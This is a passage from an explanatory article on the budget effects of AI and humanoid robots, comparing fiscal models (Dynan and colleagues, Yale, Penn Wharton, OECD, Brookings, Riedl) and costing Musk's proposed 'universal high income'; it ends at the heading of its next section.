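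These figures are uncertain. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), while the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China, as quoted by 廖. Shipment counts may also leave out robots Tesla builds for its own use. But even 80,000 a year would add less than 0.1 percent to GDP in the base case if all of them worked in America. Many of today's humanoids go to research labs or trial lines.

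Shipments are growing fast enough that this could change within a few years. Counterpoint found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier. If shipments kept quadrupling each year from about 50,000 in 2026, companies would ship around three million robots in 2029. Few products grow that fast for long, but the forecast doesn't depend on Tesla succeeding.

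American growth depends more on where the robots work than on who makes them. If Tesla made a million robots at $25,000 each, that would add $25 billion to GDP, or less than 0.1 percent. Buying an imported robot adds nothing, because GDP excludes imports, but the robot's work in an American factory counts in full. In the base case, that work is worth about $100,000 a year at average American wages. If a Chinese robot cost $30,000 and lasted five years, $6,000 a year would go abroad, and the rest of the value of its work would become American income, which the Treasury can tax.

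The Treasury would do much worse if foreign makers rented out their robots at, say, $80,000 a year, because most of the gain would go abroad as profit. Competition makes such high rents less likely. Patel mentioned Chinese humanoids that sell for $6,000 or $13,000, though Musk said they are smaller and less capable than Optimus.

A greater risk to Musk's argument is that the robots stay in China. If Chinese factories use them to make cheaper goods, Americans will pay less for imports, but the extra output will count toward China's GDP and China will collect most of the tax on it. American manufacturers that can't match the prices will pay less tax than they do now. The growth loop would also favor whichever country completed it first, and China already has the larger manufacturing workforce and more of the suppliers. Musk told Patel that without breakthrough innovations in the United States,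 "China will utterly dominate". He meant this as a reason to build Optimus, but if China does dominate, robots could transform the world economy without doing much to reduce the American debt.

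## How extra growth reaches taxes and spending

Growth of 10 percent a year would halve the debt ratio in about 17 years if the primary deficit stayed at 2.6 percent of GDP. The deficit would stay at that level only if taxes and spending both grew as fast as the economy. Different rules determine taxes and spending, and a boom that sent most of the new income to robot owners would affect both.

Dynan and two colleagues, including former CBO director Elmendorf, traced these effects in July 2026. They started from CBO's long-term projections, in which debt reaches 175 percent of GDP in 2056. They then added faster productivity growth, kept tax and spending law unchanged, and estimated how far debt would fall below the projected path.

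### Where the 39 points come from

In the first scenario, AI raises TFP growth in private businesses outside farming from 1.1 to 1.6 percent a year for 30 years. This is on top of the small allowance CBO already makes for AI. These businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP, so the direct effect on GDP growth is just under 0.4 percentage points a year. Higher productivity also attracts investment. GDP is 5 percent larger after ten years than it otherwise would be and 16 percent larger after thirty, and all incomes rise in proportion.

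Debt in 2056 is then 136 percent of GDP, 39 percentage points below the baseline but still above today's 101 percent. Of the 39 points, 30 come from spending growing more slowly than GDP and 2 from revenue growing faster. The other 7 are the net effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

The 2 points are easy to misread because the Treasury does collect much more money. Suppose GDP is $100, taxes bring in $17 and the government spends $20 on everything except interest, so the primary deficit is $3. If GDP is 16 percent larger, taxes at the same rates bring in $19.72. If spending stays at $20, the deficit falls to $0.28. If spending also rises 16 percent, to $23.20, the deficit is $3.48, which is still 3 percent of GDP. The extra revenue is the same in both cases, but it reduces borrowing as a share of GDP only if spending grows more slowly than GDP. Dynan and colleagues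 measure taxes and spending as shares of GDP, so they attribute this gain to spending.

Faster growth slightly raises revenue as a share of GDP because income tax brackets rise with inflation but not with real growth, so people move into higher brackets as they get richer. Payroll and corporate taxes have mostly flat rates, so their revenue only keeps pace with income. CBO estimates that the extra half point of TFP growth would raise revenue by 0.14 percent of GDP after 30 years. If that gain builds steadily, it averages 0.07 percent of GDP a year, or about 2 percent of GDP in total over the 30 years.

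Spending lags economic growth for several reasons. The most certain is that the law ties a new retiree's first Social Security benefit to wages but ties later increases only to prices. If wages grow half a percentage point a year faster, someone 15 years into retirement receives about 7 percent less relative to wages than they would have without the extra growth. Medicaid costs also fall relative to GDP, since fewer people are poor enough to qualify.

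Other savings come from the way CBO makes projections. CBO assumes that faster growth has no effect on Medicare spending for the first ten years, and that discretionary spending doesn't respond to growth at all. Dynan and colleagues found the second assumption implausible and let discretionary spending catch up with GDP growth after a transition. Even so, discretionary spending in their projection falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056, compared with 4.0 percent under CBO's method.

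Faster growth shrinks the old debt relative to GDP but also raises the interest rate on it, so the reduction is only 7 points. If interest rates didn't respond to growth, debt in 2056 would be another 12 points lower.

### Whether Congress would let spending lag

Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Nondefense discretionary spending and benefit programs other than Social Security and health care have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defense spending has shown none for three decades. When the economy has grown, Congress has let these programs grow with it. Revenue has no long-run trend relative to GDP either, since Congress has tended to cut taxes when people moved into higher brackets.

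If all spending kept pace with GDP, the 30 points would disappear and growth would lower the debt by only about 9 points. That is probably too pessimistic, because for about half a century Social Security has raised existing benefits only in line with prices. The savings in discretionary programs are the least believable, because the government has to pay its nurses and engineers more when private wages rise, even if it needs no more of their work.

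The late 1990s show what can happen when spending does lag. Growth was fast, the stock market boomed, and the federal government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001. Debt held by the public fell from about 48 percent of GDP in 1993 to about 32 percent in 2001. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that the surplus came from taxes on "huge realized capital gains" and higher corporate profits, and from spending restraint (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Trump, the $39 trillion national debt, rosy growth assumptions*).

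The late-1990s boom is the best precedent Musk has. It also suggests that 2 points may be too little for revenue, at least during a boom that makes shareholders rich. Revenue reached about 20 percent of GDP in 2000, well above its usual level. Growth helped a great deal to produce the surplus, but Congress had also raised taxes and capped discretionary spending earlier in the decade, and the end of the Cold War had allowed it to cut defense spending. Then share prices fell, Congress cut taxes in 2001, and the surplus was gone by 2002.

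### Who receives the new income

The other three scenarios change who benefits from AI. In the second, growth is the same as in the first, but the whole gain goes to the fifth of households with the highest incomes. Debt falls by 49 points instead of 39, because these households pay tax at higher rates. Their average federal tax rate was 25.9 percent in 2022, according to CBO, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The government saves less on Medicaid because poorer families' incomes don't rise, but the extra tax revenue exceeds the lost savings.

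In the third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any time. Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the lost output, so they use the same 49 points. They leave out the cost of supporting those who lose their jobs. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, estimates that this cost and other effects specific to AI could offset more than half of the usual fiscal benefit of higher productivity.

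The fourth scenario is closest to what Musk describes. TFP grows one percentage point a year faster, GDP is 35 percent larger after 30 years, and many workers never find another job. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. Growth is twice as strong as in the second scenario, yet debt falls by the same 49 points. If workers in the top fifth shared the gains, debt would fall by 94 points.

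| Scenario | Extra TFP growth (points a year) | Who receives the gains | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's baseline | None | | 175 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Top fifth, from work and capital | 126 |
| 3 | 0.5 | As in 2, with job losses | 126 |
| 4 | 1.0 | Top fifth, from capital only | 126 |
| 4, with gains shared | 1.0 | Top fifth, from work and capital | 81 |

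Debt is below today's level only in the last row. The 45-point difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the tax rate. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect 15 percent of the new income if it came from capital, but 25.9 percent if the top fifth received it from both work and capital.

The 15 percent is partly an estimate and partly guesswork. CBO calculates that an investment that only just covers the cost of financing it pays about 6 percent tax if it is equipment and 21 percent if it is a building. Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent as a rough average. Profits above that minimum, and income from existing assets, pay more. The corporate tax takes 21 percent of them. Shareholders then pay about 9 percent on the rest, because they can put off capital gains tax for years and their heirs can avoid much of it. Together the two taxes take 28 percent:

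1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 0.28.

They assume that AI's capital income would be split equally between the two kinds, which gives 19 percent, and they lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

The average tax rate depends heavily on the half-and-half split. If a few AI companies made huge profits because nobody could compete with them, most of the income would be of the second kind. With four-fifths of the income taxed at 28 percent, the average would be about 24 percent before evasion, nearly as high as the rate for the top fifth. If competition drove profits down to the minimum, the average would be close to 10 percent.

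For robots it could be lower still, because they are equipment, and companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they buy it. A company that buys a $25,000 robot saves $5,250 in corporate tax at the 21 percent rate. In effect, the Treasury pays 21 percent of the price and later takes 21 percent of what the robot earns. If the robot earns just enough to justify its cost, the two cancel out and the corporate tax raises nothing in the long run.

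The problem would be worse in the growth loop Musk hopes for. A company that spent all its profit on new robots would have no taxable profit left. A Brookings paper on future tax policy describes an extreme case in which AI systems run companies by themselves, reinvest most of the surplus and generate very little tax revenue. Growth would be fastest when owners reinvested the most, which is also when the Treasury would collect the smallest share of income.

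### Is capital really taxed less?

Some analysts dispute the premise that the tax code overtaxes labor and undertaxes capital. Michel calls it a "popular narrative" in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. The top tax rates give Michel's view some support. The highest income tax rate on wages is 37 percent. A company pays 21 percent on its profit, and a rich shareholder then pays up to 23.8 percent on the remainder, for a combined top rate of 39.8 percent.

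Few investors pay that much. Many hold shares through retirement accounts or charitable endowments, which pay little or no tax on them, and others don't sell. Write-offs for new equipment also lower companies' taxes. So although the top rates are a good guide to what a shareholder pays on a large dividend, they overstate what the Treasury would collect from a robot boom.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, makes a different objection. It calculated how far labor's share of income would have to fall before tax revenue fell, and considers such a fall highly unlikely because displaced workers usually find other jobs. For example, suppose workers receive 60 percent of income and pay 26 percent tax, while owners of capital pay 15 percent. If the economy grows by 16 percent, labor's share would have to drop to about 33 percent before the Treasury collected fewer dollars.

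Even if revenue keeps growing, it starts to fall relative to GDP as soon as labor's share of income declines, and that matters for the debt ratio. If tax rates stay the same, each drop of 5 percentage points in labor's share costs the Treasury about 0.55 percent of GDP a year, or about $175 billion in today's economy. The growth might still be worth having, but it would close less of the deficit than it would if labor's share held steady.

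### What other models find

The Budget Lab at Yale modeled AI's effect on tax revenue in July 2026. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, the lab found little change in revenue by 2030 if AI raises growth only slowly. In a faster scenario, GDP grows 3.3 percent a year, labor's share of income falls, and revenue in 2030 is $216 billion higher. CBO projects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times the added revenue.

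If the faster growth begins in 2027, GDP in 2030 would be about 6 percent, or a little over $2 trillion, higher than CBO projects. The Treasury would collect roughly 10 cents of each extra dollar of GDP, compared with about 17 cents of each dollar of GDP in fiscal 2026.

Stabilizing the debt ratio doesn't require a balanced budget, so the comparison with the whole deficit makes the result look worse than it is. If spending stayed at the level CBO projects, the government would borrow about $2 trillion in 2030, which would add about 5 percent to the debt. With 2 percent inflation, GDP would grow by 5.4 percent in current dollars, so the ratio would roughly stop rising, even with the weak tax revenue. An earlier Yale model, from May, produced a similar result. With faster productivity growth and full employment, debt would be 100.3 percent of GDP in 2035, about the same as now, Axios reported.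 If AI pushed people out of the labor force, it would be about 108 percent.

Both results depend on spending and interest rates. The Treasury already pays about a percentage point more on new 10-year bonds than CBO assumed, and the 2030 calculation includes no extra spending.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, take up the spending question directly. Their model, published in November, covers the 27 countries of the European Union. They write the primary deficit as a share of GDP as

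deficit = *s* − *t*ᴸ × *L* − *t*ᴷ × (1 − *L*) − *t*ᶜ × (1 − *s*) − other items,

where *s* is spending on public services such as health care and education, *L* is labor's share of income, and *t*ᴸ, *t*ᴷ and *t*ᶜ are the tax rates on labor, capital and private consumption. Automation lowers *L*. Since European governments tax labor more heavily than capital, that raises the deficit unless *s* falls too.

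In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services, initially cutting the cost of each task by 20 percent. Output rises by 12 percent. If governments provide as much health care and education as people want at their new incomes, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of GDP. If they instead keep services at their present level, output rises by 14 percent and the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of GDP.

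In the main scenario, the loss of labor income causes almost all of the increase in the deficit, and nothing offsets it because services keep their share of the economy. Higher productivity in factories and offices also raises wages everywhere, including in hospitals and schools, where productivity rises more slowly. This effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit. Governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without a larger deficit, but people would want them to expand by 11.3 percent.

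The American result could be better. European governments pay for more services directly, while the largest American program, Social Security, pays cash. Bastani and colleagues assume that cash benefits keep pace with GDP. When they tie benefits to prices or wages instead, the saving exceeds the rise in the deficit in every EU-wide scenario. American retirees' benefits already follow prices, so part of this saving would come without a vote in Congress, but health care spending is harder to contain.

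In the European model, if foreign investors finance the new machines, the deficit rises even when governments hold services fixed, because income paid abroad is not subject to the consumption tax and sometimes not to the capital tax either. The same applies to Chinese robots rented to American factories.

Penn Wharton and the OECD, which advises rich countries on economic policy, expect smaller gains. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model published a "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. That is less than 2 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO now projects for the following ten-year period. The estimate is based on Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will make the economy only 1.5 percent larger by 2035.

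Smetters, the model's director, also estimated that a full extra percentage point of growth a year would bring in about $2.5 trillion over ten years but reduce deficits by only $1.5 trillion, Lichtenberg reports, and that higher interest payments could offset half of that reduction. The revenue equals about 11 cents per extra dollar of GDP, close to the figure implied by Yale's model. Smetters expects AI to have a tiny effect on the debt in ten years, because new Social Security benefits and government workers' pay would rise with wages.

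The OECD's estimate covers rich countries as a group. In Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, from February 2026, the OECD's Filiz Unsal said that an AI productivity surge could lower their debt in 2036 from about 150 percent of GDP to about 140 percent, still far above the present 110 percent, provided it raised employment. A 7 percent larger economy would lower the ratio by the same 10 points if borrowing didn't change. A gain of 7 percent is well within the range the OECD expects for the United States, but *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, an OECD working paper, puts the gains in several other large countries up to 50 percent lower.

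| Model | Extra output from AI | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 1 | 16% after 30 years | Debt 39 points lower in 2056 |
| Yale Budget Lab, fast growth | About 6% by 2030 | Revenue $216 billion higher in 2030 |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% by 2035 | Deficits $400 billion lower over ten years |
| OECD, all member countries | Not given | Debt 10 points lower in 2036 |
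| Bastani and colleagues, services follow demand | 12% | Deficit nearly 1% of GDP higher |
| Bastani and colleagues, services fixed | 14% | Deficit 1.5% of GDP lower |

Much of the difference comes from the amount and duration of growth assumed in each model. Penn Wharton's $400 billion, together with a slightly larger GDP, would lower the debt ratio by about 2.5 percentage points in 2035. That is 1.7 points for each percent of extra output, fairly close to the 2.4 points that Dynan and colleagues estimate after allowing 20 more years for the smaller deficits to add up.

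The disagreement about taxes is larger. In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, revenue grows slightly faster than GDP because everyone's income rises together. In the Yale model, revenue grows more slowly than GDP because more of the income goes to capital. The European model has a worse result than either because it also assumes that public services grow with demand. Only that assumption turns growth into a larger deficit, and it is about government choices rather than AI's capabilities.

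The estimated benefit of AI also depends on what it is compared with. Kevin Khang, an economist at the investment company Vanguard, told Reuters that AI would most likely raise American growth to 3 percent a year through 2040, leaving debt at around 120 percent of GDP in the late 2030s. If AI fell short of expectations, he expected debt of 180 percent, because growth would slow and investors would demand higher interest. The difference is 60 percentage points, but much of it comes from a loss of investor confidence that CBO's baseline doesn't include.

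### From one extra point to eight

None of these models includes double-digit growth. Scenario 4 adds one point a year to TFP growth, and GDP growth in Yale's fast scenario is 3.3 percent. Musk's forecast would require about eight extra points. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) concluded that even productivity growth 2 or 3 points above the baseline would "not come close to balancing the budget". However, balancing the budget is harder than stabilizing the debt ratio, and Musk expects much faster growth than Reason considered.

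The results can't be scaled up in proportion. Eight points is 16 times the half point in the first scenario, and 16 times 39 is 624 points of GDP, several times the whole debt. The estimates also assume rules that Congress might not keep in such an economy. If wages grew 10 percent a year faster than prices, a retiree's benefit would lose three-quarters of its value relative to wages in 15 years. Discretionary spending that rose only with inflation would shrink from 5.9 to 2.3 percent of GDP in ten years.

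If all the gains went to capital, wages might not rise. The Treasury would collect less, but Social Security would also cost less, since new benefits are tied to wages. Dynan and colleagues probably understate this saving, because their fourth scenario doubles the spending effects of their second, in which average wages rise. With double-digit growth, the saving could be very large. Workers and retirees would then gain little from an economy that doubled every seven years, and Congress would face great pressure to share the gains with them.

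Two numbers still matter, the share of new income that the Treasury collects and how quickly spending follows. The debt equation shows how much each matters when real growth is 10 percent. The calculations below start with revenue of 17 percent of GDP and non-interest spending of 19.6 percent, for the usual primary deficit of 2.6 percent. They keep inflation at 2 percent and the average interest rate at 3.4 percent. They assume that the Treasury collects 17 cents of each dollar the economy would have produced with 1.8 percent growth, and a different amount of each dollar beyond that.

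| Revenue from each extra dollar of GDP | Growth of spending other than interest | Debt ratio after 10 years (%) | Debt ratio after 30 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 cents | As fast as GDP | 63 | 39 |
| 15 cents | As fast as GDP | 68 | 57 |
| 10 cents | As fast as GDP | 81 | 101 |
| 10 cents | 1.8% a year above inflation | 30 | Paid off in year 15 |

If each extra dollar of GDP brings in 10 cents of revenue, about what the Yale and Penn Wharton figures imply, and spending keeps pace with GDP, the ratio of debt to GDP falls for ten years and then climbs back to where it started. The primary deficit keeps widening because revenue drifts down toward 10 percent of GDP while spending stays near 20 percent. Even so, debt after 30 years is far below the 175 percent of GDP in CBO's baseline, and Congress would have had three decades to raise taxes on capital.

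The last row uses the same growth and the same weak revenue, yet the government pays off the entire debt, which is what Musk told Rogan growth should achieve. Spending on programs would still rise by about 30 percent after inflation over those 15 years, but it would fall from about 20 percent of GDP to 6 percent. Congress would have to turn down most requests for a share of the new wealth every year, even while the Treasury ran large surpluses.

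## New costs that AI could put on the budget

An AI boom would also give the government new things to pay for. People who live longer collect Social Security for longer, and people who lose their jobs to machines need support. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper from July 2026, Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash found that a "once-in-a-generation" rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036. They also found that costs specific to AI could offset more than half of that improvement.

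### What AI could take back

Their model projects the federal budget over ten years. It starts with two effects of any productivity boom, a larger GDP and higher interest rates, then adds effects particular to AI, such as lower death rates, fewer people in work and a larger military budget. The three economists ran four scenarios. The first, which produces the 2 percent deficit, is a traditional boom that raises productivity across the whole economy. The second disrupts the labor market, the third centers on health, and the fourth combines the other three. GDP growth affects the deficit far more than anything else in the model.

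They put the saving at about 5 percentage points of GDP, although the gap between 6 and 2 percent is only 4 points. The larger figure probably compares the result with the deficit CBO projects for 2036, which is 6.7 percent of GDP. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) gives the saving as $2.2 trillion, a little under 5 percent of 2036 GDP.

If AI improves diagnosis and treatment, more people will reach old age and the government will pay them benefits for more years. In a highly disruptive scenario, there would be 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036. The government spends about $42,400 a year on each retiree, according to *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026). At that rate, the extra retirees would cost about $127 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of today's GDP. But to add 3 million people by then, AI would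 have to prevent more than a tenth of all deaths after age 65, starting almost at once. New treatments usually take years to reach patients, so most of this cost would more likely come in the 2040s.

In an earlier paper, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2024) considered how AI might change death rates, the price of health care and people's demand for it. They found that by 2044 these changes could raise the annual deficit by as much as 1.63 percent of GDP or lower it by as much as 0.82 percent of GDP, about a ninth of that year's deficit. The direction of the effect is uncertain because AI could keep people alive longer, make their care cheaper, or do both.

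The labor force could also shrink. In the 2026 paper's disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people work in 2036. Bove compares this with the drop during the COVID-19 pandemic, though this one would probably be permanent. More people would claim food assistance and disability benefits, and fewer would pay income and payroll taxes.

Revenue would also fall if income moved from workers to owners of capital, who pay lower rates. Individual income taxes supplied 52 percent of federal revenue in the first part of fiscal 2026, compared with about 6 percent from the corporate tax.

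The last two costs are smaller. Higher interest rates would add about $60 billion to the interest bill by 2036, or 3 percent of the $2.1 trillion that CBO already projects. An AI arms race could add more than $350 billion to defense spending over the whole decade. The President's request for 2027 alone would raise defense funding by about $400 billion over the 2025 level, so ordinary decisions about the military affect the budget more than an AI arms race would under this estimate. The estimate could easily be too low, since nobody knows how rival countries will respond.

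New costs would have to reach at least $1.1 trillion in 2036 to offset half of the $2.2 trillion gain. Longer lives, interest and defense might cost $300 billion that year, including some growth in benefits. Paying $20,000 to each of the 6 million people out of work would add $120 billion. Most of the rest would have to be lost tax revenue, which Congress could recover at least partly by taxing capital more.

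### Support for displaced workers

In May 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale estimated the cost of helping displaced workers. It assumed that AI raises productivity growth to 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. With full employment, the deficit in 2035 would be 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, Axios reports. In two other scenarios, many people leave the labor force and the government supports them. In one, the support is at about the level of today's unemployment benefits, and in the other it is at the level of government spending on retirees.

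| Scenario | Support per displaced worker (a year) | Debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI surge | None | 118 |
| AI surge, full employment | None | 100.3 |
| AI surge, smaller labor force | $5,500 | 108 |
| AI surge, smaller labor force | $42,400 | 112 |

Angelo concludes from the Yale results that AI would stop the debt rising only if the government did not support displaced workers. But that support seems to be the smaller problem. Moving from the low to the high level of support adds 4 points to the debt ratio, or about $1.8 trillion over ten years. The difference is $36,900 a year per person, which implies that about 5 million people receive it. Giving them $5,500 a year would cost only about $275 billion over the decade, or 0.6 percent of GDP. Nearly all of the increase from 100 to 108 percent must therefore come from having fewer people at work, so finding displaced workers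 new jobs would save far more than refusing to support them.

Martha Gimbel, who directs the lab, told Angelo that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree". But even with generous support, debt in 2035 is 6 points lower than without the AI surge.

### Musk's universal high income

In April 2026 Musk posted that a "universal high income", paid by federal check, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, as Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* reports. He has not said how high this income should be, and Fortune (2026) noted in February that he had said little about what it would look like.

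The United States has about 270 million adults, and the federal government collected $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026. The cost of paying every adult would be:

| Payment per adult (a year) | Total cost (a year) | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $0.8 trillion | 15% |
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 60% |
| $42,400 | $11.4 trillion | 212% |
| $60,000 | $16.2 trillion | 300% |

The second row is the $1,000 a month that Andrew Yang proposed in his 2020 presidential campaign. The last row is a little less than a typical full-time worker earns, which seems a conservative interpretation of "high". Paying that amount would cost three times what the government collects, or about half of GDP.

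These are gross costs, which the government could reduce by ending some existing benefits and taxing part of the payment back from people who don't need it. But ending Social Security would cover only about a tenth of the $16.2 trillion. Most of the cost comes from paying people who still have jobs or other income. Paying the same $60,000 only to the 6 million people out of work in the Brookings scenario would cost $360 billion, or 7 percent of revenue.

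Growth could eventually pay for a fixed payment to each adult. If the Treasury collected 17 cents of each extra dollar of GDP and Congress spent all of it on the payment, the economy would have to be four times its present size to fund $60,000 per adult in today's dollars. At 10 percent real growth a year, that would take 14 or 15 years. If the Treasury collected only 10 cents, the economy would have to be six times its present size, which would take about 19 years. Either way, all other spending would have to stay flat after inflation, and none of the new revenue would reduce the existing deficit.

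By then $60,000 would no longer be a high income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests indexing a basic income to something like total output, so that it keeps up as the economy grows. But a payment that starts at half of GDP and grows with GDP will always cost half of GDP, so faster growth would make recipients richer without making the program easier to fund. Taxing capital to pay for it would probably require agreement among countries, because owners could otherwise move their capital abroad.

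### Would cheap goods solve the problem?

In the same post, Musk answered the objection that so much free money would push up prices. He wrote that AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* explains that new money raises prices when output stays the same, but prices are more likely to fall if output grows faster than the money supply.

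If the government raised the $16.2 trillion through taxes, the payments would not increase the money supply, but Congress would have to pass by far the largest tax increase in American history. If the Federal Reserve created the money instead, the money supply of roughly $23 trillion would grow by about 70 percent in the first year. Assuming people spent the new money as readily as the old, output would have to grow about as fast to keep prices steady, and even the double-digit growth Musk predicts would be far too slow.

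Falling prices would help in another way, because a smaller payment would buy the same standard of living. Suppose robots cut the price of half of what people buy by 90 percent, while the other half, such as rent in popular places and care from other people, costs as much as before. What costs $60,000 today would cost $33,000. Paying every adult that amount would still cost $8.9 trillion a year, or 165 percent of present revenue. Tax revenue might also fall, unless sales rose enough to make up for the lower prices.

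When users on X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk replied that AI and robots would give one to anyone who wanted it. He said output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Robots could build many more towers, but the land beside Central Park is limited. Paying every adult $60,000 at today's prices would take only about 0.5 percent of GDP in an economy a hundred times as large as today's, so Musk is right that the cost would be trivial. But even at 10 percent growth a year, the economy would take 48 years to grow that large, and the government has to manage its debt in the meantime.

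AI has raised some prices so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that prices have climbed for memory chips and other products that go directly into data centers. The effects on jobs and overall productivity still look small. The price increases are weak evidence against Musk's argument, because a building boom raises the price of materials before the new data centers produce anything.

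Musk is also unclear about how many people would need the money. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he again predicted a universal high income and said robots and superintelligence would give everyone better medical care than he gets. When a reporter called out that people without a job wouldn't get it, Musk answered, "Jobs have always changed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). If AI only changes jobs, as earlier machines did, most people will keep earning and paying tax, and the government will have little need to send everyone a check. But if AI eliminates most jobs, the government will need to send the checks while losing much of its revenue from taxes on wages.

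### Savings in health care and administration

Musk promises better medical care, and health care is where AI might save the government the most. Stanciuc notes that Americans spent $14,775 each on health care in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries. The total was about $5 trillion, and about a quarter of it went to administration. If AI halved administrative costs and every payer shared in the saving, the federal government would save about $200 billion a year, because it pays roughly a third of the national health bill. That is around 0.6 percent of GDP, or more than a fifth of the primary deficit.

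In *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (2026), Brookings fellow Jessica Riedl doubts that the government would see much of this money, because health care providers and insurers have kept many past gains in efficiency. Better diagnosis can also lead to unnecessary treatment, and patients will want expensive new technologies. If AI helps people live longer, it postpones the cost of their final illness, and they collect benefits in the meantime.

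Medicare has one defense against this. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 reduces the yearly increase in Medicare's hospital payments by the ten-year average growth of total factor productivity in the wider economy. If AI raised that growth by one percentage point for a decade, hospital payments would eventually grow about a point a year more slowly, whether or not hospitals had become more efficient. Hospitals that had not would lose money and would surely ask Congress for relief.

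In an economist's model in the Washington Examiner, AI makes productivity grow by 2.7 percent a year instead of 1.8 percent everywhere except in health care. Hospitals then have to pay higher wages without producing more, and richer patients want more care, so health spending reaches 21.7 percent of GDP in 2035 instead of 21 percent. The added health spending and higher interest rates more than cancel the extra tax revenue, and the deficit is 7.9 percent of GDP instead of 7.2 percent.

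This result depends on health care remaining slow to adopt AI, but Musk expects the opposite. Bastani and colleagues consider a case in which AI makes workers more productive without replacing them, and people get as many public services as they want. They find that the deficit rises if productivity grows more in private firms than in public services, and falls if it grows more in public services. Research they cite found that AI had less potential to raise efficiency in Sweden's welfare services than in the rest of the Swedish economy, although the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022.

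Outside health care, the savings are limited because the government spends most of its money on benefits, interest and defense. Eliminating a tenth of the 2.2 million federal civilian jobs would save $30 billion a year, but Riedl thinks this would be ambitious, since computers and the internet only kept nondefense employment from growing. AI might also prevent $20 billion to $50 billion of the estimated $186 billion in fraud and improper payments. Riedl expects the cost of buying and installing AI systems to absorb these savings for about a decade. The military has usually spent its savings from efficiency on new capabilities.

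### Riedl's total

Riedl assumes an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth, about what the technology boom added between 1995 and 2005. This would raise tax revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. She rounds the total gain up to about $1 trillion to allow for a more optimistic outcome and some administrative savings.

Riedl's first large deduction is for displaced workers. If experienced workers lost their jobs, perhaps 2 to 3 million people would need support at any given time. If companies mainly hired fewer beginners, 4 to 5 million young people might take worse jobs or find none. She estimates this would use up 15 to 40 percent of the new revenue and settles on 25 percent, or $250 billion a year. Higher interest rates would cost another $240 billion. She assumes that AI's effects on health care and Social Security roughly cancel out. After adding some interest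 saved through lower borrowing, she arrives at a net gain of about $600 billion a year.

| Effect | Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash | Riedl |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before new costs, in 2036 | $2.2 trillion | About $1 trillion |
| Displaced workers | 6 million fewer people working | $250 billion a year |
| Higher interest rates | $60 billion a year | $240 billion a year |
| Longer lives and health care | 3 million more people of retirement age | Costs and savings roughly cancel |
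| Defense | Over $350 billion more in ten years | Little or no saving |
| Net gain in 2036 | Less than $1.1 trillion | About $600 billion |

In both estimates, AI's new costs offset about half of the gain, but Riedl's interest cost is four times as large as that of the Brookings economists, who assume a much bigger boom.

Riedl considers $600 billion far too little against the $4.4 trillion deficit she expects in 2036. She assumes that Congress will continue its current policies, including tax cuts that are due to expire. Under current law, CBO projects a deficit of about $3.1 trillion. An extra point of growth and Riedl's $600 billion would reduce CBO's projected deficit to about 4.9 percent of GDP in 2036. Debt would be a little over 100 percent of GDP and almost steady, much as in Yale's scenario with full employment. With Riedl's larger deficit, debt would still be rising by about 2 points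 of GDP a year. So whether a boom like that of the 1990s would be enough depends largely on whether Congress lets the tax cuts expire.

Riedl estimates that balancing the budget would require productivity growth to rise permanently from 1.5 percent a year to about 5.5 percent. Musk expects even faster growth, but Riedl argues that such growth would displace so many workers that people would demand a basic income costing over $1 trillion a year. Divided among all adults, $1 trillion is about $3,700 each. The $60,000 version of Musk's universal high income would cost 16 times as much, which is more than all the other costs in the Brookings and Riedl estimates combined.

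## Whether growth would raise interest rates or lower prices

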